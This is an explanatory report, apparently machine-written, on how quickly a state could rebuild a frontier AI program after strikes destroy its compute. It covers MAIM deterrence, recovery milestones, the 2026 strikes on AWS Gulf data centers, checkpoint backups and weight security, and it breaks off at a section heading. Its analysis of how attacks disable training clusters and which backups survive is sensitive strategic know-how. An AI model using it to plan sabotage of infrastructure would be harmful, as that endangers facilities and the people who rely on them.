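# How quickly a state could rebuild a frontier AI effort after losing its compute

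## What counts as losing compute and as rebuilding

A frontier AI effort is the set of people, code, data, models and computing capacity with which a state, or the companies on its territory, builds the most capable AI systems. Computing capacity, or compute, consists of working AI chips and the power and networks they need. If an attack destroyed most of a state's compute, much of the rest of the effort might survive, and the state could begin reconstitution, which means restoring the lost capability to a stated level. The level matters because a state might have its existing models running again within weeks and still be years away from where it would have been without the attack.

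Interest in the subject owes much to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. It argues that a great power would regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a threat to its survival, and would act to stop the rival's project first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates the argument and describes means ranging from cyberattacks on data centers to physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs. Each power knows that a bid for dominance would provoke this response, so each has reason to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The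 thesis rests partly on the premise that AI infrastructure is expensive, exposed and slow to replace, which *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, states explicitly.

"Slow to replace" is a factual claim that an analyst can examine without settling the dispute over whether MAIM would work as deterrence. Governments may soon want the answer. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks).

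### The parts of a frontier AI effort

The buildings are the most visible parts. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, describe data centers as plain warehouses with long halls of server racks and their own power and cooling equipment. The local grid supplies electricity, and backup generators cover outages. One rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, so a state trying to recover cannot simply move AI chips into any data center with free floor space.

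*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats a cluster of 100,000 AI chips as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. A one-gigawatt site costs close to forty billion. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data center industry, uses a rule of thumb of about 800 Nvidia H100 chips and 32 million dollars of hardware per megawatt. For 100,000 chips, that gives a similar estimate of 125 megawatts and four billion dollars, excluding storage and the switches that connect the machines.

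The other parts of a frontier AI effort are files and people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts chips with data and algorithms. Anyone who has a file can copy it at almost no cost, and the copy works as well as the original. A chip performs a limited number of calculations per second, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user is occupying. Nobody can copy a researcher, but researchers do not have to live or work near the chips.

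| Part | Kind | Effect of destroying the data center |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and the network that joins them | Physical | The owner must repair or replace them |
| Building and cooling | Physical | The owner must repair or rebuild them, or find another site |
| Power supply | Physical, partly off the site | Surviving chips stand idle until power returns |
| Trained models | Files | They survive if a copy exists elsewhere |
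| Code and training data | Files | They survive if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Researchers and engineers | People | They survive unless they were on the site |

A state can lose compute without losing any chips, because a working chip contributes nothing to a training run if it has no electricity, cooling, or connection to its neighbors. One attack can also cause several kinds of damage. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports that in March 2026 Iranian drones caused structural damage and power cuts at three Amazon Web Services sites in the Middle East, and set off fire suppression systems whose water did further harm. Anyone estimating recovery time should therefore count the chips lost for good separately from those that have only stopped working. Replacing the lost chips means waiting for new ones, while the others need repairs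 or another data center.

### Training, inference, weights and checkpoints

Developers use compute in two ways, and the two recover at very different speeds.

Training is the process that produces a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose varying strengths are called weights. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The second, post-training, refines the model for particular uses with less compute and more human labor. The finished weights are a file of numbers that is, for practical purposes, the model.

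During the run, developers periodically save a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and the records the training software needs to continue. If the machines fail, the run can restart from the last checkpoint, and the developer loses only the work done since then. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) uses "weight checkpoint" for the finished product of training, whereas people who discuss interrupted runs generally mean a state saved partway through.

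Inference is the use of a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* explains that the chips in a training run must constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so training needs tightly connected clusters. Inference consists of separate queries that can be processed independently. After some compression, a model with up to about 70 billion weights can run on a single device. Each copy of a frontier model may need many chips, but still far fewer than a training cluster contains. A state with scattered surviving chips could therefore keep running its existing models but be unable to train a new one at the old pace.

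### Four recovery milestones

"Recovered" can mean at least four things:

1. Restored service: the state's existing models answer users and do work again, at a stated share of the former volume.
2. Resumed run: a training run that the strike interrupted continues from its last checkpoint at about its former speed.
3. Regained stock: the state again has as much compute as it had on the eve of the strike.
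4. Regained place: the state has the compute and the models that it would have had by then if no strike had occurred.

Restoring customer service and resuming a training run require the same chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, divides all compute among customer services, capability research and safety research, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. How much compute a government could free by cutting off customers depends on how much they were using. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* assumes that customer inference takes 37 percent of the leading company's frontier compute at first and about 9 percent later. A government that cares most about the next model may leave ordinary users without service for a long time, in which case a chatbot's slow return would be weak evidence about the state of the research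 program.

Regained stock differs from regained place because installed compute keeps growing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes in its model that installed compute doubles every six months, and this example uses that rate although it is not a measurement. Suppose that a state has 100 units of compute and a strike destroys 90. No new chips arrive for twelve months, after which deliveries resume at the rate originally planned for those dates. Moving services to the surviving chips takes a month, and the interrupted run needs a cluster of 20 units.

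| Milestone | Months after the strike | Compute the state has | Compute it would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored service, at reduced volume | 1 | 10 | 112 |
| Resumed run | just over 12 | 20 | 410 |
| Regained stock | almost 14 | 100 | 490 |
| Regained place, to within a month | 31 | about 3,200 | about 3,600 |

Without the strike, the stock would have grown from 100 to 400 units in the first year. The state has lost the 90 units that the strike destroyed and the 300 it would have added, so it stays 390 units short from then on. That shortfall is crippling when the planned stock is 490 units, but by the time the plan reaches 3,600 it amounts to about a month's growth. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* similarly finds that new chips offset most of the damage from a single strike, provided the state keeps to its building plans whatever the cost, which private investors might not do.

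Recovery takes longer if compute grows more slowly. If compute doubled every twelve months instead of every six, and nothing else changed, the state would regain its old stock after 18 months and its place, again to within a month, after 61 months.

A state may also never catch up with its old schedule. If the chip factories fall a year behind, every later delivery arrives a year late. The state then regains its 100 units after nearly 18 months, when it would have had about 760. From then on it remains at least a year behind its old schedule, unless it obtains chips faster than it had first planned or gets more out of each one.

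By the time a state in a race rebuilds its old stock of compute, that stock may be worth little. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that any fixed level of AI capability quickly becomes cheap, but that a state which settles for one will by definition lag behind the systems its adversaries may field.

### Delay as a difference between two courses

The four milestones are dates, and a delay is a difference between dates. For any goal, whether a quantity of compute or a model of a certain ability:

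Delay = the date the state reaches the goal after the strike − the date it would have reached the goal without the strike

In the example with the one-year pause in deliveries, the state had 100 units on the day of the strike and takes almost 14 months to regain them. It reaches 1,210 units in month 24 instead of between months 21 and 22, a delay of about two and a half months. If the interrupted training run had two months left, it finishes after month 14 instead of in month 2. It is then a little over a year late, plus the time needed to redo any work the last checkpoint had not saved. The delay from a single strike therefore depends on the goal, and estimates cannot be compared unless their goals are stated.

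The date when the state would have reached a given level of compute without the strike can only be estimated. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* starts from a published forecast of compute growth, subtracts the destroyed compute to get a second timeline, and compares when the two timelines reach the same level of effective compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If researchers find a method that gets the same result with half the calculation, the effective compute of the country's existing chips doubles.

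This makes the estimate harder in one respect, because better algorithms come largely from experiments, and experiments need chips. A strike therefore slows algorithmic progress too, though perhaps less than proportionally. In its standard setting, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. By the same rule, a state that lost nine-tenths of its research compute would still work at about a third of its former pace from the same starting point. That result depends heavily on the exponent, which is an assumption.

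The amount of capability a state loses from a month of delay also depends on when the delay happens. The same model uses a capability scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is AI that surpasses human scientific ability in every domain. Because better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. On those assumptions, a three-month delay near the end would leave a state halfway up the scale on the day it would otherwise have reached the top, while the same delay near the beginning would set it back far less.

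The time needed to repair or rebuild a data center is not the same as the delay to the AI program, and confusing the two is the most common error in discussions of the subject. *Compute at Scale* reported in 2023 that builders who follow best practice typically finish large data centers in under a year, and that parts of a site often open while work on the rest continues. People can easily but wrongly conclude from these figures that a strike would delay the victim's AI program by a year at most.

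But a finished hall provides no compute until it has chips, power and network connections. In the example above, a building repaired by month 6 would stand empty for another six months because no chips arrive before month 12. A new site might also have chips in storage but no grid connection. Repair time can also overstate the delay. A ruined building might take two years to replace, but if the developer resumes its training run elsewhere in three months, the building has almost no effect on when the next model appears. Repair time sets the delay only when the program has no other site to use and the chips, power and networks are all ready before the building is.

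## How much of a struck data center can be repaired

The first step in estimating the delay is to determine which chips were destroyed, which are idle, and how soon the owner can restart the idle ones.

Few real attacks offer guidance. Analysts cited by DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, think Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers probably caused the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a US company's hyperscale data center, one of the very large sites that the main cloud companies run. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, an article in the Slovene newspaper Delo, also mentions attacks on computing centers in Russia and Ukraine. Amazon's case is more useful because the company posted dated public notices as it tried to recover.

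### The record from March to November 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centers that it calls regions, and it had one in the UAE and another in Bahrain. AWS (2026) reported on its status page that objects struck one of its UAE data centers on the afternoon of 1 March, local time, and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power, including its generators. About eighteen hours after its first notice, on 2 March local time, AWS reported power failures at another UAE location and at one in Bahrain.

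AWS later confirmed the structural, electrical and water damage, and said that drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE and struck near another in Bahrain.

| Date in 2026 (Gulf time) | State of the sites | AWS's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One UAE location has no power after a fire | Several hours |
| 2–3 March | A second UAE location and one in Bahrain have no power | At least a day, then "prolonged" |
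| 30 April | The UAE region is unreliable and the Bahrain region is unavailable | Several months |
| 15 September | AWS cannot restore some of the UAE data or any data held only in Bahrain | No date; further news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027 |
| Mid-November | Neither region has reopened | No new notice |

According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said that the April forecast concerned the damage from March. The forecast did not follow a new attack on the UAE sites.

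In Bahrain, by contrast, conditions worsened after the first strike. MongoDB, a database company whose customers use AWS, warned in its incident log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) on 26 March that databases there might not work normally. On 1 April it reported that they had stopped working and that customers could no longer move them elsewhere. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech news article, dates renewed drone activity to 24 March and reports of another fire to 1 April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the first strikes and that Iranian state media called it destroyed. AWS has acknowledged only the damage from March and April.

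On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore resources and data held only in one part of the UAE region, or data held only in Bahrain. Markovic (2026) describes both losses as permanent in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS said it was replacing the affected infrastructure in the rest of the UAE region. By mid-November it had posted no further update, and its status page still listed more than a hundred services in the UAE region as disrupted. MongoDB had marked the incident "resolved" on 3 September only to tidy its status page, and said in the same post that the problem was continuing.

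AWS's forecast grew from hours to months because the company kept finding more damage. On the first day it knew of a fire and a power cut, and was waiting for permission to restore power. A day later it knew that the buildings, cooling and power systems needed repair. It announced its conclusion about the data after six and a half months. An owner's first forecast after a strike is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

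### Why the backup zones failed

AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are separate data center locations that can take over from one another. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reports that the zones of a region lie within 100 kilometers of each other. They are far enough apart that a single fire should not reach two, and close enough to exchange data with little lag. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, points out that customers are responsible for backups outside the region.

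AWS designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of any one zone, and in the UAE the service ran normally after the first zone lost power. When a second zone went down, customers began to have trouble saving and retrieving files.

One reason is that a single zone doesn't have the capacity to do the work of three. AWS soon stopped customers from starting new machines anywhere in the region. Even before the second failure, extra demand in the unaffected zones had lengthened the wait for new machines.

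The other reason is that many databases keep three copies of their data and accept changes only while a majority of the copies are in contact, since otherwise two copies could record conflicting changes. With one copy in each zone, the loss of two zones leaves a single copy that may be intact but cannot accept changes. MongoDB advised affected customers to add machines in another region, which could restore the majority and restart the database.

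The design assumes that zones rarely fail together. If each of the three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two fail in the same month is about 0.03 percent. But an attacker can strike several zones at once, so this calculation doesn't apply to an attack. For the same reason, spare clusters kept near the main ones protect a state far better against accidents than against war.

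### What recovered without repairs

AWS restored some functions through software while the buildings were out of use. By 3 March, customers in the UAE could save new files and read them back, but full access to older files still depended on the damaged equipment.

In its September notices, AWS said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Centrum.cz reports that Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery platform, moved to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored. But Christian notes that banks, hospitals and government agencies may be legally required to keep data inside the country, and those that were had to wait for local repairs.

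The quick recovery in Bahrain depended partly on timing. According to AWS, most customers there moved out between the damage to the first zone in March and the disruption of a second in April. If both zones had failed on the same day, customers without backups outside the region would have had little or no time to copy their data. A developer that keeps its model weights at a single site would face the same risk.

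These customers restored service on machines that AWS already had running in other countries. A frontier developer that loses its largest training cluster would need a far bigger block of free capacity, with all the chips closely connected.

### What the owner can salvage

AWS has not published an inventory of the damage. The Stack, a technology news site, reported soon after the strikes that Amazon would not answer questions or provide information beyond its status page. The most detailed figures come from an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained and Centrum.cz summarizes. According to the document, the strike put 14 racks of servers out of service in the worst-hit UAE building and affected another five. The document lists only one direct hit in the UAE, plus an indirect hit and a smaller fire at a second building, but AWS's public notice lists two direct hits.

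| Part | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 19 racks out of service or affected in one UAE building | How many work again, and whether AWS has moved any |
| Building | Structural damage, "significant" in one UAE building | Whether AWS must demolish any of the buildings |
| Cooling | Failed in one UAE building; AWS listed cooling repairs in both countries | Which equipment failed and whether it runs again |
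| Power equipment on site | AWS listed repairs in both countries | When power returned, if it has |
| Grid connection | No reported damage | Whether the lines and substations outside the sites are intact |

Nineteen racks would be about 1.5 percent of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which would draw 130 megawatts and fill about 1,300 racks at 100 kilowatts each. The figure for the UAE building may be incomplete, since water and heat can ruin machines that looked sound at first. Even so, a shortage of servers is unlikely to have kept the region from reopening for more than eight months, given that Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is 220 billion dollars, most of it for new infrastructure (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The building, its power and cooling, and Amazon's decision about when to reopen are more likely explanations.

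The permanent loss of data does not show how many processors the strikes destroyed, because customers' files sit on storage drives, and a processor can survive in a building where the drives do not. The lost files were the worst damage for cloud customers. A frontier developer can back up its files in advance, so losing the chips would hurt it more.

Chips that survive in a ruined building are still useful if the owner can move them. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive quoted in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), said large providers can already physically move a customer's cloud to another country. AI racks are harder to place because they draw so much power. The shell, most of the cooling plant and the grid connection can't be moved, but the grid connection could still serve a new hall on the same land.

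How soon a struck site's compute returns can depend on whether its surviving chips can be moved. A hypothetical strike on a site with 100,000 chips destroys 10,000 and leaves the rest without power or cooling. The owner moves half of the surviving chips to other halls, where they start running after three months, and the other half wait a year for repairs to the original building. The site's chips deliver no compute for three months, 45 percent of their former compute for the next nine, and 90 percent after that. If no other hall can take them, they deliver nothing for the full year.

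### From cloud sites to training clusters

The Gulf sites were ordinary cloud data centers. AWS's list of disrupted services includes two that customers use to build and run AI models, but there is no public evidence that any of the sites held a frontier training cluster. AI hardware is worth much more than ordinary servers that take up the same space. At $32 million of hardware per megawatt, nineteen AI racks would be worth about $60 million, so a burst pipe or an hour of firefighting could destroy far more value.

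AWS was also trying to make repairs during a war. Centrum.cz links the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route into the Gulf, to slower and more expensive deliveries of heavy electrical and cooling equipment. The National's *Iran attacks Bahrain in 'blatant challenge' to peace push* (2026) reports that a June agreement between the United States and Iran opened 60 days of talks that ended without a deal. Khaleej Times' *Iran targets Bahrain as regional war ramps up again* (2026) reports that Iran attacked Bahrain with drones three times in five days in mid-November. An owner that expects another strike has good reason to delay installing expensive new equipment.

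Amazon could also wait, because although it had stopped charging for the affected services, most of its customers had already moved to its other regions. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes renewed Iranian threats against companies that Tehran accuses of helping its enemies, but also reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued. Watters said that Oracle had added "a couple" of data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia within six months, though it preferred not to reveal all their locations. Builders and equipment were evidently reaching the region, so Amazon's slow pace is probably partly due to the threat against its own sites and to its priorities, although nobody outside the company can tell how much.

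A government in an AI race would be less patient than Amazon and might reopen a similarly damaged site sooner. But it might also face much worse damage, because an attacker trying to stop a training program would presumably try to destroy the chips themselves and watch for repairs, whereas the first strikes on Amazon left at least one UAE zone running. Repairing a training cluster could therefore take less or more time than Amazon's eight months, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of the typical repair time.

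## Whether the model weights survive

Amazon could not restore customers' files that existed in only one part of its UAE region. A state would likewise lose a model unless someone had already copied it to another site. How much needs to be copied depends on whether the state wants to use the model or keep training it.

### What a copy must contain

A model's owner needs the weights and the code that runs them to use a finished model, but needs the whole checkpoint to resume an interrupted training run. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) lists a checkpoint's contents as the weights, the state of the optimizer, the run's position in the training data, and the schedule that sets the size of the next adjustments to the weights.

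The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Most large runs use Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent corrections and one of their squares, to choose the next correction. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a study of checkpoint software, a developer cannot restart a run successfully without these averages.

The optimizer makes a checkpoint much bigger than the model inside it. Chips calculate fastest with short numbers, so they work with weights of two bytes each. A single correction can be too small to register in a two-byte number, so the software also keeps a four-byte copy of every weight and applies the corrections to that. The two averages take four bytes each, which brings the total to 14. For a model with one trillion weights:

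| Item | Bytes per weight | Size | Copying time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| Four-byte copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB | 53 minutes |
| Average of recent corrections | 4 | 4 TB | 53 minutes |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB | 53 minutes |
| Full training state | 14 | 14 TB | 3 hours 7 minutes |

Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, which take 1,600 seconds to transfer at ten billion bits a second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts only the four-byte numbers, which take up 12 bytes per weight, or 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. It leaves out the working weights, which software can recreate by rounding.

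Compression makes the files even smaller. *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking the weights sixteenfold and the optimizer state by half, which would reduce the 14 terabytes to about six. If the copy is needed only to run the model, not to train it further, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that models perform decently with half a byte per weight. At that size, a trillion weights fit on a portable drive and can be sent over the same connection in under seven minutes.

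### How checkpoints leave the cluster

Developers save checkpoints frequently because large clusters often break down. *BitSnap* reports two machine crashes a day during training for Meta's older OPT model and eight a day for Llama 3.1.

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the training software cuts it into slices and gives each slice to several chips. To save a checkpoint, one chip per slice writes out its copy, and these chips all write at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of how its developers trained a family of open models, describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 training steps. The system deletes older checkpoints to free space but usually keeps one from every 5,000 steps.

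Frequent saving slows the run, while infrequent saving leaves more work to repeat after a crash. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-weight model Ling-1T, gives a formula for the best interval in minutes:

Best interval = √(2,880 × minutes of training that each save costs ÷ failures per day)

Ling-1T's developers chose to save every 48 minutes. That would be the best interval if, for example, each save delayed training by 0.8 minutes and the run failed once a day. *Check-N-Run* (2020), a system for training recommendation models, already saved every half hour by default, and the speed of its connection to storage limited how often it could save.

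These intervals suit ordinary breakdowns, which leave the storage intact. *TierCheck* (2026) describes systems that keep copies in a machine's own memory, the memory of neighboring machines, and remote storage. If a whole group of machines fails, only the remote copy is left. Remote storage is separate from the training machines but may be in the same building. *K2-Horizon*'s developers had storage at the cluster and also ran a scheduled job that uploaded finished checkpoints to Amazon S3, a commercial cloud service. If a strike had destroyed the cluster's site, only the uploads would have survived, provided Amazon kept them somewhere else.

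Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could move its training to other facilities after losing one. Continuing a run already under way would require a recent checkpoint stored outside the destroyed building.

### How much work a strike wipes out

Wang and colleagues show that a breakdown at a random moment wastes an average of n/2 × m × t of chip time, where *m* is the number of chips, *n* is the number of steps between checkpoints, and *t* is the time per step. As a rough check, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that a run on 504 chips, which saved every 2.2 hours during one stage, lost an average of 0.98 hours in each of 23 abnormal stops. The formula gives 1.1 hours for that interval.

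After a strike, what counts is the interval between copies that leave the site, and a copy is useless until all of it has arrived. If the developer starts a new copy every *T* hours and each takes *c* hours to transfer, the newest complete copy is between *c* and *c* + *T* hours old when the strike comes. Therefore:

Average work lost = number of chips × (T/2 + c)

For 14 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, *c* is 3.1 hours:

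| A new off-site copy starts | Average training time lost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the last one has arrived | 4.7 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Every day | 15 hours | 27 hours |
| Every week | 3.6 days | 7.1 days |
| Never | The whole run so far | The whole run so far |

With daily copies, a strike on a cluster of 100,000 chips would waste about 1.5 million chip-hours on average. Ordinary breakdowns can waste about as much in a single training run. *Checkmate* (2025) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 419 failures while training on 16,000 chips. At one checkpoint every 30 minutes, Meta would have had to repeat 4,096 chip-hours per failure, or 1.7 million in all.

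Repeating 15 hours of work takes 15 hours on an equally large cluster and more than six days on one a tenth the size. By mid-November, Amazon's Gulf regions had been out of normal service for eight months, so even six days is short by comparison. A developer that sends a checkpoint off site once a week therefore loses little by having to repeat work, while one that never does could lose months of training.

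### Where finished weights are

To answer a query, a chip needs the weights in its own memory or in that of other chips it can reach, so every site that serves a model holds a full copy. RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, a public online service, and the premises of another organization that runs the model.

| Location | Released model | Unreleased model |
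|---|---|---|
| Training site | Probably | Yes |
| Research and internal systems | Probably | Probably, perhaps at the same site |
| Public inference sites, including partners' clouds | Yes | No |
| Off-site backup | If the developer made one | If the developer made one |
| Downloads by the public | Only if the developer published the weights | No |

Customers who use a model online do not receive its weights. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, one developer says it provides access this way to keep control of them. Adding users does not in itself create more copies, but serving a million users usually takes several data centers, each with a copy. Destroying a popular model would therefore mean destroying all of those sites and every backup.

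An inference site holds only the weights, possibly in compressed form. The developer could use them to put the model back into service and fine-tune it, but could not resume the original training run without the optimizer state.

### Security against theft

Every extra copy is also something to steal. RAND defines five security levels, from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It points out that strong protection of one copy is useless if a thief can take a less secure one. Its recommendations therefore reduce both the number of copies and the ways out:

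| Level | Recommended limits | Effect on backups of the trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Few storage locations, all under central management; at most 20 people able to copy the weights | Researchers cannot make spare copies of their own |
| 4 | Hardware that caps yearly output at, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size | The weights would take 20 years to cross the connection |
| 5 | An isolated network that releases at most 50 gigabytes a month | The weights would take more than three years, the full training state 23 years |

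A developer can still make a backup under these rules, but not through an automatic upload of the kind that *K2-Horizon* describes. RAND would allow a full copy for purposes such as setting up a new data center if several people, including a senior executive, approve it. At level 5, weights may also leave the isolated network inside sealed hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such hardware in 2024.

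An encrypted backup stored elsewhere is also unreadable if the only keys are destroyed with the training site, and RAND's Level 5 forbids any alternative way of recovering a lost key. RAND focuses on theft and does not cover keeping the weights available, so a developer that followed only its advice could be badly prepared for a strike.

A newer proposal puts more emphasis on survival. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, includes availability among its objectives. It would keep model weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and on a network with no outside connections. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

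A courier could therefore carry checkpoints to an enclave in another city. If one left every day and the trip took 12 hours, a strike would wipe out 24 hours of training on average and 36 at worst, which is not much more than with a daily upload. Most of the expense would be the other enclave, which needs its own shielding, guards and vetted staff. The draft leaves open whether developers could train one model across several sites under these restrictions. If they could, more than one site might already hold a recent copy.

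Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect the value of its models to come increasingly from internal research and less from customers. Such a company might not release its best model for a long time, if ever, so no public inference site would have a copy. The model the state most needs to preserve may therefore be stored in the fewest places. Under the MAIM thesis, a rival would also have the strongest reason to attack when a company is this close to automating AI research.

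One additional copy can remove much of this danger. Suppose that each site has a 10 percent chance of destruction and a 2 percent chance of theft, all independent of one another:

| Copies, each at its own site | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that someone steals the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | About 4 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | About 6 percent |

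The second copy reduces the chance of total loss by nine percentage points and the third by less than one, while each adds about two points to the risk of theft. One attacker could strike both sites, as with Amazon's availability zones. A second copy therefore protects the model less than the table suggests, unless it is far from the first or the attacker doesn't know where it is.

Other security proposals could make the weights more likely to survive. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI wants AI platforms to support backups and to recover training after failures or cyberattacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level-5 sites for running finished models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A developer with such a site away from its training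 cluster would have a well-guarded spare copy of the weights, although the one-way hardware might make it hard to get them out.

### If every copy is gone

In the worst case, the state could start again from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many measures of ability, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points.

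The four-month estimate is probably too low for a state that has lost its most advanced models, because it compares released models and a secret model would probably be ahead of those. Nobody outside the company could measure how far ahead.

The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months would become nearly eight. It also notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and that poor service from these companies may exaggerate the gap.

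Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more favorable in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judging that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that drove most of Anthropic's rapid growth. A state that mainly needed AI for such work might lose little by switching to them.

A lag of four months means that a closed model first reached the current level of open models four months ago, not that the state could catch up in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. To close such a gap, the state would have to do new training with whatever compute it had left.

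Training a replacement model might take less compute than training the original. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months later and, if both estimates are right, used about an eleventh of the compute. A state that lost nine-tenths of its chips might therefore still be able to train a model as capable as the one it lost, although its rivals would have advanced in the meantime.

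The value of this fallback also depends on the country. In Epoch AI's table from May, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. People all over the world can download Kimi K2.6, so an attack on China could hardly eliminate it. The United States would fall further back if it had to rely on open-weight models, and might have to build on those from its main rival.

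### Training data, code and research logs

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes frontier training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value, with weights, proprietary algorithms and training data in one place. Backing up only the weights would leave the algorithms and training data vulnerable.

RAND cites a rumor that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. Copying 10 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes a little over two hours, and after that the developer has to copy only material that changes. A petabyte of images and video would take more than nine days. Developers could collect much of their data again from the public web or commercial suppliers, but they would also have to repeat the cleaning and sorting. A checkpoint records a position in the training data, which is usable only if the developer has the same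 data in the same order.

A checkpoint is of little use without the developer's code, which takes up little space. The checkpoint is saved in slices that fit a particular arrangement of chips, and the developer needs software that can reassemble them, especially if it has to resume training on different hardware. Research logs matter for the next model because they record which ideas failed as well as which worked. A laboratory that lost them would have to use scarce compute to repeat experiments.

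RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, rather than held in a single file like weights. RAND is concerned that this makes it easier for spies to obtain, but it also makes a strike on one building unlikely to destroy all of it. The strict security that Thiergart and colleagues propose would remove some of that protection, because it would also keep sensitive research and software on the isolated network, where employees could not leave copies on ordinary computers.

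## Whether the researchers and their know-how survive

Backups can preserve a laboratory's weights, code and logs, but its staff also know things that nobody has written down. If those people died or scattered, the state could struggle to train its next model even with a copy of every file.

### The argument from nuclear weapons

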